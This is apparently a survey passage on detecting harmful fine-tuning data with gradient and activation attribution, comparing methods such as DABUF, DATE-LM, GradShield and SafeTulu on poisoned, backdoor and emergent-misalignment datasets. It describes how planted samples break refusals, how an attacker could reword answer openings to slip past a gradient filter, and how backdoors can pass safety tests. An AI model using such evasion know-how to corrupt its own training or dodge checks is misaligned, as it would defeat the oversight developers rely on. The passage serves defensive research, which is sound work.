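An experimenter can test a suspicion score by hiding samples with a known fault in an ordinary dataset, scoring every sample, and counting how many of the hidden ones rank near the top. The test needs no leave-one-out retraining, so it is practical even for models with several billion weights.

These experiments measure how well the score separates samples labeled bad from the rest. People or classifiers assign the labels by judging the text, so the labels may not match what training on a sample does. He et al. found that training on harmless lists and mathematics problems can considerably weaken a model's refusals. If the ordinary part of a dataset contains such samples, the test counts them as false positives when the score flags them. A text classifier that ignores them does better on the test but protects the model less well.

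Some samples labeled as bad do little damage. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, a fine-tuning set with 100 samples from a collection of toxic conversations gave an attack success rate of 16%. Replacing these with 100 openly harmful answers raised the rate to 98%. Experimenters can check whether the hidden samples do harm as a group, but this doesn't show which samples are responsible. *DATE-LM* ran this check and found that models trained with its unsafe samples behaved less safely than models trained on the ordinary data alone.

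Hidden samples also tend to come from a different source than the data around them, so they may differ in length, layout and topic as well as in harmfulness. If the harmful samples are questions and the rest are dialogue summaries, a score that only recognises summaries will separate them very well. The task can be much harder when the two groups look alike, as with insecure and secure code, where separation was near chance.

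Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* criticises existing benchmarks for relying on deliberately poisoned data, and instead studies a fault that arose without poisoning. While the language model OLMo 2 7B trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Because nobody planted the samples behind that change, there is no list of known bad samples to check a ranking against, so researchers have to test a detector by filtering out the samples it flags and retraining the model.

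### Neutral tokens in unsafe answers

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, introduced a detector called DABUF. To test it on rare unsafe data, they mixed unsafe samples into about 41,600 ordinary conversations from the large UltraChat dataset, using 97 samples in one test and 65 in another. They reported that less than 0.025% of the data was unsafe, but these counts give about 0.23% and 0.16%. Those shares are six to nine times the stated figure, though still low enough to make the task hard.

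Their main finding is that when the target is a long unsafe answer, neutral tokens can outweigh the unsafe ones in its gradient. Only a few tokens make the answer unsafe, while many are neutral ones found in any fluent text, such as stop words and harmless facts. The gradient of the whole answer averages over both.

This can make a harmless sample rank above an unsafe one. Suppose unsafe tokens have the gradient (1, 0) and neutral tokens (0, 1). A target answer with 5 unsafe tokens out of 100 then has the average gradient (0.05, 0.95). A long harmless answer has (0, 1), and a short answer with half its tokens unsafe has (0.5, 0.5). The harmless answer ranks first because its cosine with the target is almost 1, while the unsafe answer's is only 0.74. Without the neutral part, the target would be (0.05, 0), and only the unsafe answer would have a nonzero cosine with it. The gradients of real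 neutral tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, so the effect is weaker than in this example.

A newer version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, bases its method on this finding. Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA) reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the target examples and the training samples, and it works with either gradients or hidden states. In tests on filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias, DRA significantly improved existing attribution methods and beat the best previous detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. An attribution method can also detect a new category of harm from a small set of examples, while a classifier can recognise only the categories it was trained on.

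He and colleagues limited the same dilution more crudely, by scoring only the opening tokens. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also attributes the poor performance of weight gradients to noise, but it instead compares activations and the gradients with respect to them. It applies this method to harmful content, backdoors and contaminated knowledge. Using activations does not by itself remove the neutral tokens, since they have activations too.

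### Refusals that resemble unsafe data

Developers who want a safe model often add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. These samples share topics and much of their wording with the unsafe samples a filter is meant to remove. A good detector has to tell the two apart, because removing the refusals would make the model less safe.

*DATE-LM* tested detection by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe samples in 10,000 UltraChat conversations. The unsafe samples came from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench, and the target set came from held-out samples of the same sources. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included refusals and other safe answers that resembled the unsafe samples in style.

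The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three sources. This measure is similar to average precision, and a random ranking would score below 0.01 here.

| Detector | Scoring model | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | its own | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | its own | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | its own | 0.269 | 0.253 |
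| Hidden-state similarity | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Gradient dot product | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| Hidden-state similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |

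Every gradient method in the table does far better than chance but worse than the two best classifiers, even without lookalikes. Adding lookalikes widens the gap, because the gradient scores lose between a fifth and almost half of their value while those of WildGuard and Llama Guard hardly change. *DATE-LM* examined the 100 most suspect samples and found that a substantial fraction of those flagged by attribution methods were safety data.

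Correcting for curvature did not help. On the 1B Llama model, EK-FAC fell from 0.609 to 0.334 and DataInf from 0.552 to 0.304, close to the plain dot product. The cosine consistently did better than the dot product, as one would expect if gradient length reflects an answer's length more than its harmfulness.

All three gradient methods did worse with the 8B scoring model than with the 1B model. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause, but the result counts somewhat against the view that using a small scoring model just trades accuracy for less compute. Hidden-state similarity improved with the larger model and reached an almost perfect 0.989 without lookalikes. It fell to 0.585 with lookalikes, which suggests that it had mostly detected the topic or style of the unsafe sources.

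The two-anchor experiment by He and colleagues probably explains the losses, because the target sets in *DATE-LM* contain only unsafe examples. The benchmark includes neither a two-sided target nor DRA, so it tests the standard form of these methods rather than the best available one.

Yijun Pan and Jiaqi Ma worked on both DABUF and *DATE-LM*, so the benchmark's results do not come from rivals of the approach. DRA can outperform classifiers even though classifiers outperform ordinary gradient scores, if removing the neutral tokens makes as much difference as the DRA results suggest. The unsafe samples in these tests are also the kind that classifiers can recognise. A classifier that finds 80% of toxic chats may still find almost none of the harmless-looking samples that weaken refusals, and finding those samples is the reason for computing gradients.

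*DATE-LM* also removed the 30 samples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained the models. The retrained models were safer, so the ranking was useful even though it was imperfect.

### GradShield's score and threshold

A ranking does not say where to stop removing samples. Hu and colleagues designed GradShield for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, where nobody knows in advance how much of a dataset is harmful. The procedure is as follows:

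1. Fine-tune the model on all the data and test its safety. If it passes, release it without filtering.
2. If it fails, score every sample at the original model's weights.
3. Choose a threshold from the distribution of the scores, and remove the samples above it.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, then test its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it is safe but performs poorly, raise the threshold. After a fixed number of attempts, reject the customer's request.

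The score of a sample $x$ uses one harmful request $x_s$ as its probe:

$$h(x) = u(x) \cdot \nabla\left[\text{logit}_{\text{I}}(x_s) - \text{logit}_{\text{Sure}}(x_s)\right]$$

Here $u(x)$ is the processed gradient from the earlier theorem, which relates the score to the leave-one-out effect in short training runs with small updates. A high score means that training on the sample should make "Sure" more likely relative to "I".

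Hu and colleagues chose "I" and "Sure" by tracking the most likely first token of models' responses to harmful requests as fine-tuning made the models less safe. Before fine-tuning, that token was "I" for every harmful request they gave to two Llama models and for about 85% of those they gave to a Qwen model. As the models trained on data that included harmful samples, "Sure" replaced "I" within 10 to 15 steps in two of them and within 20 to 25 steps in Llama 2 7B.

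An attacker who knew this could start every harmful answer with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this." to the start of each one. Fine-tuning without a filter gave an attack success rate of 100%, and GradShield reduced it to 7%. The logit of "Sure" had still risen, so the score did not depend only on the first word of the training answers.

To set the threshold, GradShield fits the scores with a single normal distribution (mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$) and with a mixture of two normal distributions. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield assigns each sample to one of the mixture's two groups and sets the threshold at the highest score in the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it sets the threshold at $\mu + 2\sigma$.

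The mixture matters when a lot of the data is harmful. Suppose harmless samples have scores with mean 0, harmful ones have mean 6, and both have standard deviation 1. If 100 of 1,100 samples are harmful, $\mu + 2\sigma$ is about 4.5, which catches about 93% of the harmful samples. If half the data is harmful, $\mu + 2\sigma$ rises to about 9.3, and nearly every harmful sample falls below it. A mixture would put the threshold near 3 in both cases.

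When a filtered model fails the safety test, GradShield refits the distributions to the remaining samples. It also keeps an upper and a lower limit on the threshold's rank, as in a binary search, and moves each new guess some distance inside them so the search cannot stall.

### GradShield's experiments

Most of the experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless samples and 100 harmful ones. The harmless samples usually came from SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries. The harmful samples came from one of three sources. LATharm pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. RTA consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model. Identity shift follows Qi and colleagues' obedient-agent conversations and contains little that looks harmful.

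Hu and colleagues compared GradShield with two content filters and four other defences. SafeInstr adds 100 refusals to the training data, BackdoorAlign adds 11 safety examples with a secret prefix, Safe LoRA adjusts the weights after training, and SEAL learns which data to select. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 100 harmful requests. The identity-shift figures are averages over five random seeds.

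| Defence | LATharm | RTA | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| BackdoorAlign | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Safe LoRA | 99 | 18 | 62 |
| SEAL | 98 | 15 | not tested |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The identity shift results are the best argument for using gradients. Filtering with Llama Guard left an attack success rate of 53%, because the text contains little that a content filter can recognise, while GradShield reduced the rate to 1%. On the openly harmful LATharm data, GradShield's advantage over Llama Guard was only six percentage points.

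SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign did better than GradShield on RTA, but the differences there mean little. Attack success in these experiments is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so a harmless answer in unusual words also counts as a success. GPT-4.1 rated the undefended RTA model's answers at 1.31 on average, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is full compliance. With that average, at most 8 answers in 100 can have been rated 5, so at least half of the 16 apparent successes were rated lower.

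With LATharm as the harmful data, GradShield also worked when the harmless samples were news articles, school mathematics or science questions. Attack success fell from at least 96% to between 0% and 5%. Compared with fine-tuning on all the data, accuracy was three points lower on the easy science questions, two points lower on the harder ones, and about the same or better elsewhere. That comparison omits Llama Guard, the strongest competitor on LATharm. On three other language models, GradShield reduced attack success to 1% or less.

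The amount of harmful data made a much bigger difference. With the dataset fixed at 1,000 samples, the attack success rates in per cent were:

| Harmful share | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | not needed |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | not needed |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

Hu and colleagues describe attack success as consistently below 6%, which is true of most of the experiments. It was exactly 6% for RTA and 7% for the altered openings, and with 90% harmful data a quarter of the requests still succeeded after two rounds. A customer whose data is mostly harmful is unusual, and a company could turn that customer away.

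These experiments go further than a ranking test because they retrain the model. But removing 100 openly harmful samples would restore safety no matter which method found them, so the retraining mostly confirms that filtering by the score removed the planted samples. Hu and colleagues report safety and task performance, but not the filter's precision or recall. Good task performance does not rule out that the filter also removed a fair number of harmless samples, because a model can learn to summarise dialogues about as well from 900 samples as from 1,000.

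Detection also depends on what the scoring model has already been trained on. When Hu and colleagues used models that had trained on a mixture containing harmful samples, the scores no longer separated harmful samples from harmless ones, and training on the filtered data produced harmful models. Models trained only on harmless data remained good scorers. This complicates the advice from LESS to take gradients after a warm-up run, because warming up on a random part of a contaminated dataset could damage the scorer. A safety filter would therefore need clean data for its warm-up.

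Hu and colleagues describe the scoring pass as a 25% overhead on a typical fine-tuning run of four passes, but that figure excludes retraining. A contaminated dataset needs four passes for the first run, one for scoring and up to four for the second run, or about nine in total. For a clean dataset, the only extra work is the safety test.

### Relying on the safety test

The whole procedure depends on that test, which Hu and colleagues assume accurately reflects how safe the model is. They exclude backdoors and attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher, since a model can pass the test and still misbehave when its input contains the trigger or the cipher.

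If the test misses a fault, GradShield stops at the first step and never computes a score. A model that refuses every harmful request but gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions would pass. A model can also pass by chance, since one that complies with 3% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all 100 in a random sample.

The assumption may be reasonable for familiar kinds of harm if a company has a broad set of safety tests. It is least reasonable for emergent misalignment and other faults that nobody has thought to test for. Scoring every dataset, even when the model passes the first test, would remove the dependence on that test. But the score would still use a refusal as its target, so it might not detect those faults either.

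### GradSentry: detection without a target

GradSentry, a filter for backdoor samples, needs no target set. It looks at the shape of each sample's gradient, using a quantity called spectral entropy. In its usual form, this takes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a gradient matrix, which give the size of the matrix along each of its main directions, and computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

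The entropy is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole matrix, and $\log 4$, or about 1.39, if four directions contribute equally. Multiplying the gradient by −1 would reverse the effect of training on the sample and change the sign of an alignment score, but it leaves the entropy unchanged.

Spectral entropy therefore cannot show whether a sample conflicts with a given behaviour, but it can help find backdoors when the trigger and the behaviour it sets off are unknown. A target-based method lacks that information when an attacker has hidden both. Li and colleagues got their best results on backdoors with a target that specified the affected answer token. GradSentry would be a poor substitute for a target when the aim is to protect refusals, because a sample that weakens refusals may have a gradient of ordinary shape.

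When every sample in a dataset is clean, GradSentry retains 97.17% of them and wrongly removes the other 2.83%. At that rate, it would remove about 1,180 samples from a clean dataset the size of DABUF's, more than ten times the 97 unsafe samples that Pan and colleagues planted.

### How many flagged samples are bad

A short formula shows how far a detector's precision falls when bad samples are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad samples in the data, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of good samples that the detector flags. Then

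$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 0.2% of the samples in a dataset of 100,000 are bad, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 190 of the 200 bad samples and wrongly flag 998 of the 99,800 good ones. Its precision would be 190 out of 1,188, or 16%.

The same imaginary detector would look very different in the experiments described above. The table assumes 100 bad samples for *DATE-LM*, slightly more than the paper used.

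| Dataset | Bad samples | Good samples | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradShield, main experiments | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| *DATE-LM*, without lookalikes | 100 | 10,000 | 49% |
| DABUF, larger unsafe set | 97 | 41,600 | 18% |
| DABUF, smaller unsafe set | 65 | 41,600 | 13% |

If 0.2% of the data is bad, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the original rate, to reach 50% precision. A small test can hardly establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flags none of 1,000 good samples, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.3%, so its precision could be as low as 39%.

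Removing a fixed share of the dataset gives even lower precision. Reddy and colleagues removed the top-ranked 20% of theirs. If 0.2% of a dataset is bad, at most 1% of the samples in that top 20% can be bad, even when the ranking is perfect.

Low precision is a minor problem if the goal is only to filter the data. In the example with 100,000 samples, the detector removes 1.2% of the data, and losing that much will rarely hurt a model. Someone who reviews the flagged samples has to read about six to find a bad one, compared with 500 without the detector. But low precision is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which samples caused a fault, since five out of six flagged samples are harmless.

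Filtering also does harm if the false alarms are concentrated in one valuable kind of data, as they were with the lookalikes in *DATE-LM*. Suppose the good samples include 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, and most of the 998 false alarms are among them. The filter would then remove most of this safety training data along with the 190 unsafe samples, even though the overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%.

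## Retraining experiments that remove the flagged samples

Retraining without the flagged samples is a stronger test than a detection test, because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. A sample counts as bad only if training on it does harm, so a harmless-looking sample can count, and an offensive one that teaches the model little does not. But retraining measures only the combined effect of the removed samples. If the retrained model behaves better, they did harm on balance, although some may have been harmless or even useful.

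Removing the flagged samples can improve a model even if the score chose them poorly. For example, removing any data shortens training, which can weaken whatever the model was learning. In an experiment that Rosser and Lee posted on the Alignment Forum, removing a random half of a contaminated dataset cut the share of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. A good test therefore compares the filter with removing the same number of samples at random, and with a content classifier, to show whether judging samples by their text would have worked as well.

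A retraining experiment needs several runs per condition, since runs on the same data can differ a lot. Three runs by Reddy and colleagues on one unfiltered dataset gave an average mathematics score of 52.6% with a standard error of 8.2 points. One pass over 80% of a dataset also makes 20% fewer weight updates than one pass over all of it, but repeating some of the remaining samples makes the number of updates equal.

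### The unequal influence of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used all four controls in experiments on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, one each about cars, careers and education. Fine-tuning on any of the three causes emergent misalignment. All 5,900 training samples in each dataset are bad, so a filter has to find the ones that contribute most to the misalignment.

In most of the experiments, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA for a single pass. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects ranging from a pan of burning oil to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and they counted any answer rated below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, over 95% of the answers were aligned.

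Each condition has 12 models, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders, which together give 5,280 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of a rate near 45% would be about 0.7 points. The real error is somewhat larger because answers to the same question are correlated.

The target gradient came from judged answers, with good and bad answers to each question contributing opposite signs. Paulo and colleagues compared it with the gradients of the training samples at the end of training, using either the cosine or EK-FAC, the curvature approximation. These are the approximate results for career advice after removing 20% of the samples:

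| Samples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard classified every sample as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the samples by its classification probabilities. They point out that these probabilities aren't calibrated for this purpose and that a better content-based ranking may exist.

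Removing the least influential samples changed the model about twice as much as removing the most influential ones. One interpretation is that mild bad advice dilutes the worst advice. This is consistent with another result from the same paper, in which training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

The differences stayed almost the same when Paulo and colleagues repeated samples to equalise the number of updates, so shorter training does not explain them. Ranking the samples by their loss or length predicted little or nothing. A target gradient built from half of the questions filtered about as well when the test used all 44, which suggests that the scores also work for questions that did not supply the target.

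The ranking mattered more when training used only samples from one end of it. With 5% of the data, or 295 samples, one selection led to about 60% misaligned answers and another to 20%. Training on 1% produced little misalignment at first, but those 59 samples fill only four batches, so training ended before the learning rate had finished its ten-step warm-up. When the samples were repeated for as many updates as a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it.

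These results don't show whether the score orders all the samples or only identifies the extreme ones, so Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by score, split it into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each. Misalignment rose with the score across the whole range, though not from every bin to the next. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top bin than for random samples, and about 20 points lower for the bottom bin. Ranking the data with WildGuard produced a similar but mostly weaker trend.

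The cosine did almost as well as EK-FAC. In the tests of *LoRIF*, by contrast, dropping the curvature correction removed most of the score's accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that these runs were short, at about 370 updates. Another is that errors in individual samples' scores partly cancel when a filter removes more than a thousand samples at once.

Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what makes a sample influential. The most influential career advice tends to be confidently absurd. One answer tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming they worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential answers recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who asked for advanced training. A language model rated how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but these ratings correlated only moderately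 with influence, and choosing samples by them changed misalignment less than choosing by influence.

Part of the ranking may reflect how well a model learns the narrow task from each sample. Models trained on the least influential 20% of samples gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

### Labels and effects can disagree

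When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Their main text is ambiguous about which filter worked better after retraining, but EK-FAC did slightly better in the appendix results.

All the samples that WildGuard removed were bad advice, compared with 96% of those that EK-FAC removed. After a 20% cut, bad advice therefore made up 37.5% of the remaining data with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. The EK-FAC dataset contained more bad advice but produced a slightly less misaligned model, so the samples EK-FAC removed must have been more damaging.

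WildGuard's accuracy could help only a little in this test, because even a perfect filter would have left three-fifths of the bad samples in place. Rosser and Lee ran a version in which a filter could remove them all. They mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 most suspect samples and retrained.

| Ranking method | Share of bad samples removed | Misaligned answers |
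|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise answers that show the behaviour. The judge reads each sample. Both did far better than EK-FAC, which did not clearly beat random removal. With 800 answers per model, a difference of 1.8 points is within sampling error.

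Here too, the number of bad samples removed does not determine the result. Activation similarity removed fewer of them than EK-FAC did, but left half as much misalignment. So EK-FAC seems to have picked out the more damaging samples in one study and missed them in the other. This difference may be due to the targets. Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad answers to the same questions, and if Rosser and Lee's target had no such contrast, it could have had the faults of one-sided targets. But reading the data is clearly the better method when bad samples are easy to recognise and the filter is allowed to remove all of them.

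### Filtering by a trait

Kowal and colleagues ran similar experiments with a direction in activation space as the target. Each of their four datasets was half good and half bad, and the bad halves were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on each dataset for one pass. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

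Removing the highest-scoring samples reduced the evil trait in the Qwen model on every dataset. Concept Influence, which keeps the gradients and the curvature correction, gave the best results. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of samples often made the model more evil than training on the whole mixture. On insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a selected subset.

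The two fast methods, projection difference and the vector filter, use activations instead of gradients. They did well when the bad samples resembled the trait, as with opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong mathematics. The text of a wrong sum isn't evil, so its activations probably don't point in the evil direction, even if training on it moves the model that way. Gradients should be most useful for samples like this.

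Gradient methods were not always the best, however. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on two of the four datasets with Qwen, and the vector filter worked well on Llama. Conventional influence functions, which target a set of answers, did worse in those tests than the methods based on a trait direction. The choice of target seems to have mattered at least as much as the use of gradients.

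The vector filter takes the least compute of the methods and also did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base Qwen model on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. Training on everything raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8.

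That is a good result for a method that needs no backward pass, but safety improved by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a run that used 20 times as much data. Evil scores rose with the amount of training data, so some of the gain probably came from training on less data.

### From insecure code to SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues first tested detection on the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment. They took two models already fine-tuned on that data, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, and collected the models' misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used these answers as the target and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by gradient similarity.

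The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen, which is a weak separation, and 0.865 for Mistral, which is a strong one. With the original models, before fine-tuning on insecure code, it was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between the code and the broader misbehaviour becomes detectable only once a model is misaligned.

The separation could also partly reflect which samples the model had already seen, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure samples but not on the secure ones, and training on a sample changes its gradient. Testing on insecure code held out from the fine-tuning would help settle this. In either case, the signal appears only after the damage, so it can help trace a fault but not prevent it.

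The next experiment filtered Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 samples. The target was 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, SafeRLHF, grouped into clusters. A small Qwen model scored every Tulu 3 sample, and removing the 20% closest to a cluster produced SafeTulu. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent when an optimised string of characters follows each harmful request. Each figure is a mean over three runs, with its standard error.

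| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| Language-model judge | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

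SafeTulu had the lowest rate on every model. Its rate was 15 points lower than with random removal on Qwen, about 10 points lower on the small Llama, 7 on Olmo and 3 on the large Llama. With only three runs per condition, the difference between SafeTulu and the judge on Olmo could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues report only one number of training steps, 2,297, so the filtered and unfiltered runs probably had the same number of updates.

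The gains were smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that uses several innocent-looking questions to lead the model towards a harmful answer. Attack success fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points compared with training on all the data. Changes in scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics were mostly within the noise. The models also refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they did not become safer by refusing everything.

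The comparison with the judge is less fair than it looks. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored each sample from 0 to 5 in whole numbers, and samples tied at the cut-off were chosen for removal at random. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of several very different subsets, including mathematics, code and tables.

Reddy and colleagues think the nearly equal rates for mathematics show that the judge reacts only to surface content. More likely, the judge gave almost all of the mathematics samples a 0, and the random draw then removed about 15.5% of them. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and close to three-quarters of its removals were random.

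The results for different removal fractions support this. The table shows attack success in per cent for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

When 5% or 10% of the samples are removed, the two methods are too close to distinguish with three runs. The gradient score leads by 8.7 points at 20%, where the judge had probably run out of samples to flag. The lead shrinks to 4.7 points when each method is compared at its best fraction, but this still suggests that the gradient score finds harmful samples the judge cannot detect.

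The gain disappears when the filter removes 40% of the data, presumably because it discards samples that support safety. It already discards some of these at 20%. SafeTulu leaves out about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two Tulu 3 subsets meant for safety training, and the removed samples include plain refusals of harmful requests. The same confusion between refusals and unsafe data weakened gradient scores in *DATE-LM*'s detection tests. A filter that kept the refusals might do better.

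A two-sided target should help with that. He et al.'s two-sided method beat random removal by 5.7 points on Qwen and 4.7 on the small Llama but made little difference on the other two models, and SafeTulu did better on all four. SafeTulu's lead is hard to interpret because the two methods differ in more than the safe anchor. SafeTulu compares each sample with its nearest cluster of unsafe answers, while He et al.'s method uses one average for each side. The safe answers in SafeRLHF may also be poor anchors, since an answer can be safe without being a refusal.

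Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in what the filter removed. The removed mathematics samples contained error messages from failed code more often than the kept ones. Simple requests for a Python function and word problems solved by plain arithmetic were also over-represented. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct help may teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that these are only correlations. Length alone does not explain the pattern, since the removed samples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 major subsets. One could test the idea by removing only the samples with error messages and retraining.

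### Whether scores transfer between models

The scores used to create SafeTulu came from a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the filtered data made four other models safer, including one 13 times as large. This is encouraging for anyone who lacks the compute to calculate gradients on the model they plan to train. But Reddy and colleagues did not filter the data with each model's own scores, so the experiment does not measure how much is lost by using another model's scores. The Qwen model, which is the most closely related to the scoring model, improved the most.

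Paulo and colleagues computed scores with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each model, removing the 20% of samples that its own scores ranked most influential led to less misalignment than removing the 20% ranked least influential. The rankings differed between models. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Scores from two runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

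Filtering one model's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than using the model's own scores. Using scores from a model in the same family did not reliably help. For instance, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had half the effect on the 7-billion-parameter version that the smaller model's own scores had.

Transfer can also fail completely. In the insecure-code test, Reddy and colleagues swapped the misaligned answers that the two models used as targets. The Mistral model separated insecure from secure code almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own, with an AUC of 0.832. But the Qwen model's AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247 with Mistral's answers. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups in the wrong order, so a filter based on it would remove the secure code first.

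The studies' results may differ because some datasets are more varied than others. Tulu 3 ranges from tables to jailbreak attempts, and scores from two models can match on the broad differences between such groups without matching on the differences within them. The bad-advice datasets contain only one kind of sample, so the ranking depends on finer distinctions. Reddy and colleagues offer a related explanation, that emergent misalignment depends on a less direct connection between data and behaviour, which is more specific to each model. A score borrowed from another model is therefore a reasonable first filter for a large, varied dataset, but a poor guide to which of several similar samples caused a fault.

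### Probes and forecasts as alternatives

Some alternatives to gradient scores use the model's internals without computing gradients. Goodfire tested one on the unplanted fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model complied with harmful requests if they came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. For 150 such requests, Goodfire subtracted the activations of the earlier model's refusal from those of the later model's compliant answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. It ranked the training pairs by whether the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in that direction.

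Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and then retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. This was a larger reduction than with an adaptation of LESS or a language model that rated toxicity. Once the probe's direction was available, ranking the dataset took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for LESS. When the fewest pairs were removed, however, LESS and the toxicity judge reduced harmful answers more than the probe did.

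Other repairs worked better than removing the top pairs. Many of these pairs had the wrong answer marked as preferred, and swapping their labels cut harmful answers by 78%, though it slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had produced the data, and leaving out everything from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. The faulty pairs were easy to spot because an explicit or insulting answer was preferred to a refusal, so this test provides little evidence about samples that look harmless.

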